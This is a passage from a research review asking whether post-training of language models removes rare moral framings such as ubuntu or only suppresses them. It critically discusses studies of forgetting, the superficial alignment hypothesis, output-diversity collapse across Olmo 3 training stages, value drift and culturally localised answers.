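They also caution that a model may seem to have forgotten an item when it has only become harder to test. For instance, some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, where the scoring could miss them. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports a similar split in small assistants fine-tuned on new facts. Their scores collapsed on tests that required written answers but barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam scored by the probability the model assigns to each option.

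Some forgetting is probably real interference between new and old knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned models on 8,000 facts the models had already learned and 8,000 new ones. Accuracy on other previously learned facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but it stayed stable when the training included no new facts. In another experiment, invented facts about places with realistic names interfered with the model's knowledge of real places, whereas a million facts about random strings of characters caused almost no forgetting.

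Ubuntu might be exposed to this kind of interference because it overlaps with ordinary family advice, which is common in conversations with assistants. The effect was smaller with Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions, where accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below the base model. In the main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues reduced the drop in accuracy from 15 points to about 2 by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities, much as the KL penalty does in preference tuning.

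Neither group sorted its main results by how often an item appeared in the pretraining data. Harmon and colleagues grouped questions by subject, while Kaplan and colleagues measured forgetting mainly on factual questions that the model had consistently answered well. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey, asserts that post-training puts an "alignment tax" on rare knowledge but does not measure it. Whether post-training makes models forget rare items more than common ones appears to be untested.

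### What a fair comparison needs

A concept the base model never had can look like one that post-training deleted. Suppose researchers show a base model 200 pairs of replies and ask which reply in each pair expresses ubuntu. If the model lacks the concept and picks at random, it will get about 100 right. If the assistant also picks at random, it will get about 50 of those 100 wrong. Post-training would then seem to have removed half of the base model's ability to recognize ubuntu, although neither model ever had the concept.

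Harmon and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the number of changes they would expect from guessing. But their correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, and a model that only partly understands ubuntu might get each case right 60% of the time. If researchers selected the cases it got right once and tested the same model again, it would fail 40% of them without any further training. Rare concepts are probably the ones models understand least reliably, so this error could make post-training seem especially harmful to them. Running the base model several times on each case would show how much its answers vary without post-training.

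Poor prompting of the base model causes the opposite error. If a base model responds to a question about ubuntu with more questions, researchers may conclude that it never learned the concept and overlook a real deletion. A few examples in the prompt can show the model the expected format, but they should involve other concepts so that they don't teach it ubuntu.

A fair test therefore starts with the exact base model that developers turned into the assistant, and counts only cases that the base model reliably gets right. The test also needs a common moral concept for comparison. If answers about personal autonomy get worse by as much as answers about ubuntu, the damage isn't specific to rare concepts.

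The best additional control would be a model trained from scratch without any documents about ubuntu, like the second model that Kandpal and colleagues trained. It would show how well a model can do using only general knowledge about families and obligations. If the ordinary base model did no better than this control, the assistant's failure would not be evidence that post-training deleted the concept. But training from scratch is affordable mainly for small models, which are also the least likely to have learned a rare concept.

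## The superficial alignment hypothesis and its tests

The superficial alignment hypothesis is roughly the claim that post-training only selects among things a base model can already do. If so, a concept such as ubuntu should survive post-training. The evidence for the hypothesis is fairly good on ordinary assistant tasks, since a small amount of training, or just a well-written prompt, can turn a base model into a passable assistant. But that evidence concerns how little post-training has to add. Researchers testing the hypothesis have mostly not studied whether post-training also removes anything.

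### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue many kinds of text, including forum arguments, instruction manuals and fiction. On this view, post-training teaches it to produce only the kind that reads like a helpful assistant, and a small set of examples should be enough.

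To test the hypothesis, the researchers fine-tuned a Meta LLaMa base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers. They selected 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the others themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers kept to one style. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, the strongest assistant at the time, in 43% of cases. LIMA also did better than a model the researchers had trained from the same base on 52,000 examples.

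LIMA could hold a coherent conversation even though its fine-tuning set contained none, and adding 30 example conversations made it much better at this. Thirty examples seem too few to teach the skill from nothing, so the base model had probably learned most of it already.

### Comparing models word by word

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the effects of post-training one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They had an assistant answer a question, always choosing its most probable next token. At each step, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token.

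When the chat version of a small Llama 2 model wrote an answer, the token it chose was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Across three pairs of models, only 5–8% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Most of these were typical of an assistant's style, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The words that carried the facts were usually the base model's first choice. The base model and the assistant also diverged less as an answer went on.

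This method provides little evidence of how the base model would have begun a reply, because the base model always continues text that the assistant has written. If the assistant opens its reply about the brother's debt with a sentence on protecting the sister's finances, the base model will readily continue on that theme, whether or not it would have started there itself. This limitation matters because the framing of an answer is likely set at the beginning, where Lin and colleagues found the most divergence.

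A token's rank can also stay the same when its probability changes greatly. In the earlier illustrative example, preference tuning cut the ubuntu framing from 2% of default answers to 0.014%, while the usual framing was the most likely both before and after training. At the word where the two framings diverge, the assistant's token would therefore also rank first in the base model, and the method would record no shift, even though ubuntu had become about 140 times rarer. To look for losses, researchers could reverse the comparison by taking answers in which the base model uses ubuntu and checking how the assistant ranks their tokens.

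Lin and colleagues also made base models act as assistants without further training. Their prompt, URIAL, consists of general instructions and three example questions with answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 5. The base model Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. A large Llama 2 base model also scored higher than its chat version (4.74 to 4.67), but the small one scored lower (4.33 to 4.47).

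Later work found that this success was less general than it looked. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tests a wider range of base models on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up. On the first question, every prompted base model scored lower than its official assistant except the large Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The prompted models did much worse on the follow-up, possibly because URIAL contains no example of a longer conversation.

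In one of URIAL's three examples, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole his money. The sample answer comforts him, explains what is ethically wrong with the idea and suggests something constructive. Lin and colleagues included the example to demonstrate style and safety, but it also demonstrates one way to frame a wrong between friends. With this example in its prompt, a base model may well frame the sister's question the same way, so even a prompt meant to set the style can narrow how a model frames moral questions.

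Lin and colleagues also thought that post-training could harm a model. Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, while the fine-tuned version answered that it had not. They took this as a sign of forgetting, although one wrong answer could equally be a failure of recall. They also cited an earlier result in which fine-tuning a Llama model on one set of instructions cut its score on a group of reasoning tasks from 36.9 to 2.8.

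### Whether narrower answers lose anything useful

Post-trained models give more uniform answers than base models. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked whether the missing variety included useful information. They sampled five answers from the small Llama 2 base model and five from its chat version for each of 434 questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, such as how to manage one's time better.

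Similarity here is the share of word stems that two answers to the same question have in common. It rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the assistant on controversial questions, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on open-ended ones. But the assistant's answers were also much longer, averaging 412 words on the controversial questions compared with 37 for the base model. One assistant answer often covered what the base model had spread over several. When a base answer contained something that the assistant's answer lacked, GPT-4 tended to rate that base answer as unhelpful.

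On controversial yes-or-no questions, the base model usually took one side, while the assistant usually presented both. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the range of views.

They then tried to prompt the base model to produce the assistant's answers. Their most successful prompt contained the assistant's answers to similar questions and a summary of the answer the base model was meant to imitate. On open-ended questions, the best of five attempts had a similarity of 0.33 to the assistant's answer, while the assistant's own answers had an average similarity of 0.34 to each other. On controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. This comparison favors the base model, because it sets its best attempt against an average and because the summary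 already contained the rough content of the answer. Still, the result is good evidence that the base model could produce such answers.

This design is a weak test for rare framings. If a base model uses ubuntu in 2% of its answers, five samples have only about a 10% chance of including it, so for most questions the test could not detect its loss. When an ubuntu answer did appear, GPT-4 would rate its helpfulness, and GPT-4 is a post-trained assistant that might mark down an unfamiliar framing. If it did, the test would count the loss of that framing as the removal of an unhelpful answer.

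Longer answers may not make up for the loss of a framing either. A list of eight considerations about the debt can include a line on family harmony and still present the sister's finances as the main problem. Lake and colleagues found no viewpoint that post-training systematically suppressed in their data, but they warned against assuming that assistants handle diverse viewpoints well elsewhere. They also noted that their method cannot detect perspectives the base model lacks.

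These three studies all used models from 2023 and relied at least partly on general judgements of quality. Critics of the hypothesis objected mainly to that reliance.

### Style levels off early, but skill keeps improving

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000 for some tasks, and tested them on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Performance followed a power law in the number of examples, so each tenfold increase in data multiplied the score by about the same factor. They did not see the early plateau that the hypothesis had led them to expect.

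GPT-4o sorted the models' wrong answers by type of error. The models had learned the required format after about 100 examples, but their reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size, 7,500 examples for mathematics.

They also trained a Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of school mathematics. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the test problems, while the mathematics-trained model solved 46.5%. GPT-4o still preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time, because their good style hid the bad mathematics. A judge could make a similar mistake about ubuntu by preferring a warm, fluent reply about togetherness to a plainer one that applies the concept.

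It remains unclear whether the mathematical training taught a new ability or made an existing one easier to use. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. The original hypothesis is too vague to settle the question because Zhou and colleagues did not say what counts as a capability or a format.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model gains when only its last step is retrained to imitate an assistant. This step converts the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. Retraining it mostly affected stylistic words. Mathematical reasoning needed changes to earlier layers, so by this definition post-training is only partly superficial.

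### Measuring superficiality in bits

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vague terms with a quantity that researchers can estimate. It first defines a task as a set of possible inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an output scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

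Next they choose a level of performance, δ, such as 90% accuracy. The complexity of the task at that level is

C(T, δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

This adapts Kolmogorov complexity, a standard notion in computer science, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A program that solves word problems from scratch would have to be very long, because it would have to contain an understanding of both English and arithmetic. The program can be much shorter if it is allowed to use a trained model. So they define a second quantity,

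C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest such program when it can use the model's weights θ for free

The model's information about the task is the first length minus the second. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a short program is enough for many complex tasks once it can use a pretrained model.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues write programs, measure their length and score, and keep those that no other program beats on both counts. These lengths are upper bounds on the true minimum. Some of the programs put a few worked examples in the prompt. Others contain a set of examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering, and the longest ones contain new weights to add to the model. The model itself compresses all the text that the programs store, and standard software libraries don't count towards the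 length.

Some very short programs worked well. Olmo 3 32B, a model whose weights and training data are public, scored 72.2% on school mathematics with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. Without a program, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues can therefore reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a task may need very little information to reach one level of performance and much more to reach a slightly higher one. Raising Olmo 3 32B from 72.2% to 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as much as reaching 72.2%, and much longer programs brought no substantial further gain. The restated hypothesis is compatible with the continuing improvement that Raghavendra and colleagues found, but only because it no longer predicts that performance levels off early. It also sets no limit on how long a "short" program may be,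 as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge.

They then compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B scored at most 67.6% on mathematics, with a program of about 5 million bits, and 68.5% on a test of following instructions, with 25 million bits. The post-trained model reached nearly all of its best performance with a program of about 10,000 bits, roughly the size of a prompt. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, showed the same pattern, and its best mathematics score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after post-training.

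Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. Users have to give the base model megabytes of examples or extra weights, but only have to ask the assistant. By the researchers' definition, though, a shorter program means the model contains more information about the task. Some of that information could have come from the post-training data, which for both models included training material for these two tests. The researchers accept that this may explain part of the effect.

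The SmolLM3 result in mathematics fits the hypothesis less well. The pretrained model reached its best score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the model's weights at the precision used. A program that long could contain a complete replacement for the model.

### What program length could tell us about ubuntu

The same definitions could apply to a moral concept. The task could be to answer questions about family quarrels in terms of ubuntu, with people who know the tradition scoring the replies. If an assistant has only stopped using the concept by default, the program can be a single line asking for an answer in terms of ubuntu, about 200 bits of plain text. If the assistant has lost the concept, the program must be longer because it has to explain what ubuntu is.

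However, an explanation of ubuntu is short by the standards of this research. Five hundred words take up about 24,000 bits before compression, while the 1.2 million bits that raised Olmo 3's score in mathematics could hold about 25,000 words. A model that had lost ubuntu completely might therefore still count as easy to adapt, because the program could supply everything that was missing. The finding that adaptation takes only kilobytes is reassuring about mathematics, which nobody can teach from scratch in a few pages, but much less so about a concept that an encyclopedia entry can convey.

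A more useful test would compare the base model with the assistant made from it. If the assistant needs a longer program than the base model to give equally good ubuntu answers, post-training has made the concept harder to reach. Vergara-Browne and colleagues made this kind of comparison for mathematics, instruction following and two other standard language tasks. Developers often train assistants directly on such tasks, so finding shorter programs for them doesn't rule out longer ones for abilities that the training never used.

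### The inference to rare moral concepts

Benchmark averages, like token counts, can stay stable while a rare concept disappears. Harmon and colleagues found that base models trained to reason before answering showed large gains in mathematics and logic and little forgetting overall, but a lot of forgetting on questions about sports and films.

A moral framing also fits badly into the division between knowledge and format. It resembles a format in that the same base model can describe the debt as a problem of boundaries or as a breach between siblings, and post-training can make one description the default. But LIMA's formats were things like acknowledging the question before answering it, which can be changed without changing the advice. Starting from the estrangement changes what the problem is and what the brother and sister owe each other. Working that out is closer to the multi-step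 reasoning that Raghavendra and colleagues found improving long after the style had settled. If post-training can improve a way of reasoning and not just the style of the answers, we can't assume that it leaves unchanged the ways of reasoning it never exercises.

The imitation experiments also leave open whether an assistant can still produce everything its base model could. Lin and colleagues and Lake and colleagues showed that base models can produce answers like an assistant's, but the assistant may have lost other answers in post-training. To rule that out, someone would have to collect the base model's rarer answers and try to get them from the assistant.

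The scale of post-training also matters. LIMA's training set had about 750,000 tokens. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report that the developers of Olmo 3 used about 45 billion tokens in post-training, 60,000 times as many. LIMA is evidence that a small amount of post-training can be enough to make an assistant, and so little training probably does leave most of a base model intact. Training on tens of billions of tokens produces much better assistants, but the argument from LIMA's small training set doesn't apply to them.

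If the hypothesis were nevertheless true of ubuntu and the base model had learned the concept, post-training could at worst cause default suppression. Naming ubuntu in the prompt would then be enough to get a faithful answer. A few dozen training examples would restore the framing to default answers, much as 30 conversations improved LIMA's dialogue. The improvement would also carry over to cases unlike the examples, such as the hospital's visiting hours.

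If the hypothesis were false for ubuntu, the assistant would fail when given only the concept's name, even though the base model had succeeded with it. The assistant would need an explanation of the concept, and its answers would keep improving slowly with further examples, as they did in mathematics.

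## What base and post-trained models say when nothing is specified

The simplest way to look for effects of post-training is to give a base model and the assistants made from it the same prompts, without asking for any particular perspective, and compare their answers. Researchers who have done this find that post-trained models give a much narrower range of answers, including on questions about values. Much of the narrowing happens in supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning begins. But these studies measure general variety or political stance, and none tracks a rare moral concept such as ubuntu.

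### Three routes from one base model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which its developers had released from each stage of three different post-training routes. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories. One task used 500 prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics with participants from 75 countries.

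Their main measure of variety relies on an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Then

semantic diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers

Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. A score near 0 means that the model gives essentially the same answer every time.

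For the Think route, the developers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the base model on about 2.3 million worked solutions and answers written by two other models. They then applied DPO, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right. For the Instruct route, they started from the fine-tuned Think model, trained it on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and then ran separate DPO and reinforcement learning. For the RL-Zero models, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

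The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity remained after each stage.

| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, average of 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Think, PRISM | 25% | 22% | 22% |
| Instruct, PRISM | 35% | 24% | 22% |

On average, Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity in SFT and changed little afterwards. Instruct lost 38% in SFT and another 23 percentage points in DPO, so the two models ended up with nearly the same total loss. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

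On PRISM, both assistants' answers ended up 78% less varied than the base model's. SFT accounted for 97% of the total drop in Think and 84% in Instruct. DPO reduced Instruct's variety further, but most of the loss on questions about values came before DPO.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the routes to the training data, because answers from only two teacher models are likely to resemble each other. This is plausible because Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but narrowed at different stages. However, the two fine-tuning sets also differed in content and format, and Instruct's fine-tuning started from a model that had already collapsed, so the study can't isolate the effect of having more teachers.

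The RL-Zero result offers limited reassurance about reinforcement learning in general, because rewards for correct mathematics, working code or following a format put little direct pressure on how a model discusses a brother's debt. A reward model trained on people's preferences between pieces of advice could have a very different effect. The RL-Zero models were also poor assistants, scoring about 49% on a test of following instructions, compared with 79% for Think.

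### Whether retraining brought the variety back

Instruct's second round of fine-tuning is the study's closest test of whether the narrowing can be reversed. Across the 15 tasks, it recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that the first round had removed. On PRISM, it recovered only about 13%, raising the score from 0.100 to 0.141, compared with 0.408 for the base model. On WildBench, the other task that Karouzos and colleagues class as a test of value pluralism, the score fell further, from 0.160 to 0.129.

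The broader examples may have brought back variety that post-training had only suppressed, or the model may have learned new kinds of answers from them, since they included answers written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The weak recovery on PRISM is equally hard to interpret. Other assistants' answers about values may have been nearly as uniform as Think's, in which case the second round would have done little to bring back anything the model had retained.

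### How little a rare framing affects the score

A semantic diversity score mostly reflects common answers. Suppose a base model frames 2% of its answers about the debt in terms of ubuntu, and two answers are 0.4 apart on average if they share a framing and 0.6 apart if they don't. Only about 4% of pairs would mix the framings, so the diversity score would be 0.408, which happens to match the base model's score on PRISM. If post-training deleted ubuntu and changed nothing else, the score would drop to 0.400.

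So the 78% fall must come almost entirely from changes in more common answers. A model could also lose a rare framing while its diversity score held steady or rose. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can detect narrowing but cannot tell which perspectives disappeared.

The sampling settings make rare framings even harder to see. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. A lower temperature makes a model choose its most likely words more often. They also limited each choice to the most likely next words that together make up 95% of the probability, which can hide a rare framing in the base model's answers as well as the assistant's.

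Some of the lost variety may also have been worthless. A base model can ramble, contradict itself or answer a different question, which all raises its diversity score. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues remeasured diversity among only the correct answers. On the instruction-following test, 83% of the narrowing remained, so most of it was a real loss of variety among correct answers. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% remained. PRISM's questions have no agreed correct answers, so the same check isn't possible there. GPT-4.1-mini rated the assistants' answers on PRISM above the base model's more than 80% of the time, but, like GPT-4 in the work of Lake and colleagues, it might underrate an unfamiliar framing.

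Karouzos and colleagues also measured whether answers to the same prompt contradicted one another. On PRISM, Think's answers still did on balance, while Instruct's no longer did. They could not tell whether Think had kept some range of opinion despite the similar wording or was just inconsistent.

### The stances that fine-tuning sets

Measures of semantic diversity cannot show which views become more common. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' stances on contested topics changed during training. They took 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At intervals during training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or took no side. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed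 with 92%.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion weights on two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated. When they fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on WildChat, its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 0.15.

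The models largely copied the stances in the data. Among the examples related to the 11 topics, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced discussion. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so a model can acquire a moral or political default from data that nobody chose for that purpose.

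Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference-tuning methods to the fine-tuned models: PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm used for RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference point. With two standard sets of human or AI preferences, they report "minimal to no value drift", but some of the changes they measured were considerable on a scale from 0 to 1. With one of these datasets, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and lowered neutrality by 0.24. PPO raised support by 0.20. On immigration, SimPO reduced neutrality by 0.17, nearly half as much as WildChat had increased it in the earlier example. Other shifts were close to zero, and DPO's largest on the three topics was 0.13. The results support the claim that preference tuning often changes stances less than SFT can, but not that it leaves them unchanged.

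They attribute the smaller shifts to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take much the same stance and differ in style, length or tone. Such pairs provide little direct training signal for changing the model's stance. To test this, they generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a value and the other opposing it. When the supporting answers were preferred, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support for abortion by 0.84. When they reversed the preferences, opposition rose by 0.90. So preference tuning can overturn the defaults set in SFT if the preferred answers consistently take a different stance from the rejected ones.

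PPO changed the same model's stances on abortion by no more than 0.01. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to its KL penalty, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. But they also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO, which may explain part of the difference between the two methods. For models fine-tuned on Alpaca first, they report that PPO cut support for climate action by 0.41. But they give exactly the same shifts for a Llama and a Qwen model, so at least one set of numbers is probably a mistake.

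These stances differ from moral framings. One person may oppose the death penalty because it violates a right to life, and another because a community that kills one of its members diminishes itself. GPT-4o would classify both answers as opposition. A model could therefore switch completely from one framing to the other without its stance drifting, or become more neutral while still describing the issue in the same terms.

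Still, standard preference data had less effect on stances for a reason that may also apply to framings. If both replies about the debt recommend clear boundaries, we can't tell from a judge's choice between them how an ubuntu reply would have fared. In that case, the example answers in SFT are the more obvious source of the default framing. A developer who blamed only the reward model might recruit judges from southern Africa and find that SFT had already made ubuntu replies too rare for them to see.

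Later training can reduce the framing further. If SFT cut it from 2% to 0.2% of default answers, even the modest reward deficit of 2β from the earlier example would cut it to about 0.03%. Broader fine-tuning data may not be enough, because preference tuning can remove variety that SFT left in place, as it did with Instruct during DPO.

### Different answers without different concepts

Varied answers do not always reflect varied concepts. People might name different colours for "jealousy" because each has a firm but different association, or because they are all guessing. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in populations simulated by older models with 7 billion parameters.

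In one task, 150 simulated people each chose a colour for 199 words, twice per word. The population contains distinct points of view if the same person's two choices for a word are closer together than choices by different people, but if they are equally far apart, the differences are noise. Human participants in an earlier experiment showed clear individual differences, with an average score of 15.82, and none of the models scored close to that.

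The other task used questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. From the pattern of answers, the researchers estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each animal or US politician. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most of the models scored far lower and didn't show more disagreement over politicians than over animals.

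Preference-tuned models generally had less diverse populations than the instruction-tuned models they were paired with. In the similarity task, preference tuning was associated with a drop of about 0.08 in the probability of multiple concepts. The Gemma models were an exception under some settings. In some pairs, different developers had fine-tuned the two models separately from the same base, so differences in SFT data could also have contributed. These results give some reason not to blame SFT alone, but they are little evidence of how diversity changes between the base model and the finished assistant, because Murthy and colleagues excluded the study's only base model from both tasks after it gave too many unusable answers.

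To create the simulated people, Murthy and colleagues mostly either raised the temperature or put a description of a person in the prompt, including details such as race, age, home town and occupation. As a control, they replaced the descriptions with unrelated or scrambled sentences from Wikipedia, which increased diversity more than the descriptions did. Variety alone is therefore weak evidence of moral range. A model that gives ten different answers about the debt may be drawing on several outlooks or merely responding to noise, and only consistent use of a concept across related cases would suggest the former.

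The study shows that preference-tuned models can represent less disagreement about ordinary concepts such as colours and animals, but these are very different from moral concepts such as ubuntu, for which it gives no estimate. Everyone in the human comparison groups was also recruited in the United States or by researchers based there.

### More moral words in a narrower range of answers

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026), however, reports that models trained with RLHF have a richer moral vocabulary than base models or models tuned for coding, with more terms about rights, dignity and fairness. If so, post-training may add moral language instead of removing it.

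The study's data don't support the comparison with base models, because none of the 13 models it lists is a base model. Only one is tuned for coding, and it has also been post-trained. Its sparser moral vocabulary is weak evidence that the choice of training data affects how a model talks about morality, but one model isn't enough to establish that RLHF is the cause.

Kasat and colleagues collected more than 600 answers from language models to six well-known dilemmas, such as whether to steal food or break a promise. They then used language models to sort the answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The lowest stages involve avoiding punishment and pursuing self-interest, the middle stages involve meeting social expectations and following rules, and the highest stages involve abstract principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers,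 compared with roughly 20% of people's. The models' average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 to 5.61.

They interpret this as "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned to sound morally mature without the reasoning that such language normally expresses. A stage score cannot establish this. Two answers can appeal to quite different abstract principles and still be scored at the same stage, so a constant stage does not mean that the models gave the same answer to every dilemma.

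The scale may also fit ubuntu poorly. An answer that starts from the estrangement between the brother and sister could be scored at the middle stages, as concern with social expectations, even though the claim that persons become persons through others is as general as any claim about rights. A model that switched from ubuntu to individual dignity might therefore wrongly appear to have matured.

Post-training can make minority framings rarer even if it enriches moral vocabulary. Suppose a base model gives ten short answers about the debt. Six offer only practical advice, three discuss whether the brother has been fair, and one expresses ubuntu by describing how the breach has diminished them both. After post-training, all ten answers mention fairness, dignity, respect and boundaries. The average answer contains more moral terms, but all ten now describe the problem in the same way, and none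 expresses ubuntu.

Karouzos and colleagues found a similar contrast between wording and meaning. They measured semantic diversity and also counted the distinct words and phrases in each set of answers, adjusting for length. On PRISM, the adjusted count rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.74 for Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.408 to 0.091. Part of the rise could be due to the base model repeating itself, which would lower its count. But the result shows that a model can use many more expressions even as its answers become much more alike in meaning.

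Answer length also complicates counts of moral terms. Lake and colleagues found that assistants' answers to controversial questions were much longer than base models', and a longer answer has more room for moral words of every kind. The same word can also express different concepts. An answer might say that repayment would restore the brother's dignity, meaning his self-respect as an independent adult. Under ubuntu, his dignity would depend on his place among other people, so the same sentence could imply that reconciliation should come before repayment.

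### Why silence cannot distinguish suppression from loss

An assistant that suppresses the concept of ubuntu by default and one that has lost it could get identical results on every measure described above. Their answers could be equally uniform, take the same stances and contain the same moral words.

More samples would help only if they included a good ubuntu answer, which would be evidence against the idea that post-training had deleted the concept. Sixteen answers per prompt are too few even to show whether the base model used the framing. Without the restrictive sampling settings, a framing used in 2% of answers would still have only about a 28% chance of appearing in a set of sixteen.

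Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse lies in the model's weights and that developers cannot fix it merely by changing how the model generates its answers. When they made Think skip its written reasoning, its answers were no more varied on most tasks. On PRISM, its semantic diversity rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. This is good evidence that the reasoning format was not causing the narrowing, but it does not show that any concept was deleted. A model that still has the concept of ubuntu but tends to leave it out also stores that tendency in its weights. Skipping the reasoning also gave the model no new cue to use another perspective, because the prompts still did not ask for one.

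## What models produce when the concept is asked for

An assistant that never brings up ubuntu by default may still use it well when a user asks. If it does, post-training has not deleted the concept. Researchers have mostly run this kind of test on facts about countries, such as local names, laws and customs. Models often give American answers until the prompt names another country, and then get the local answer right, as we would expect if post-training had only changed the default. But assistants are often worse than their base models at using examples to adapt to a person's views, so changing the prompt doesn't always override the default.

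### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A model is unlikely to give a faithful ubuntu answer by luck, but it can fail to give one for many reasons. The prompt may be unclear, the model may treat it as a request about tone, or the researcher may have sampled an unusually poor answer.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model that has the concept answers 60% of prompts naming ubuntu faithfully, while a model that has lost it does so 2% of the time. A success is then 30 times as likely from the model that has the concept, but a failure is only about 2.5 times as likely from the model that has lost it (98% versus 40%).

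Ten failures in a row would favour loss by nearly 8,000 to 1 if they were independent, but they seldom are. Ten rewordings of one prompt may all fail for the same reason, such as an unfamiliar name for the concept.

The prompt can also make success too easy. If it explains ubuntu so fully that a model without the concept succeeds half the time, a model with the concept is only 1.2 times as likely to succeed.

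Even a convincing success shows only that post-training did not delete the concept completely. If the base model succeeded on 90% of the prompts and the assistant on 60%, post-training would still have made the concept harder to use.

### What changes when the prompt names a country

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered orange, although most pumpkins in Japan are green. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green.

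To measure this effect, they asked each question in both English and a local language (Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali), with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Each of the roughly 12,000 questions had two options, usually one American and one local. Some asked which name or city was most likely the user's, and others were about food, laws and customs.

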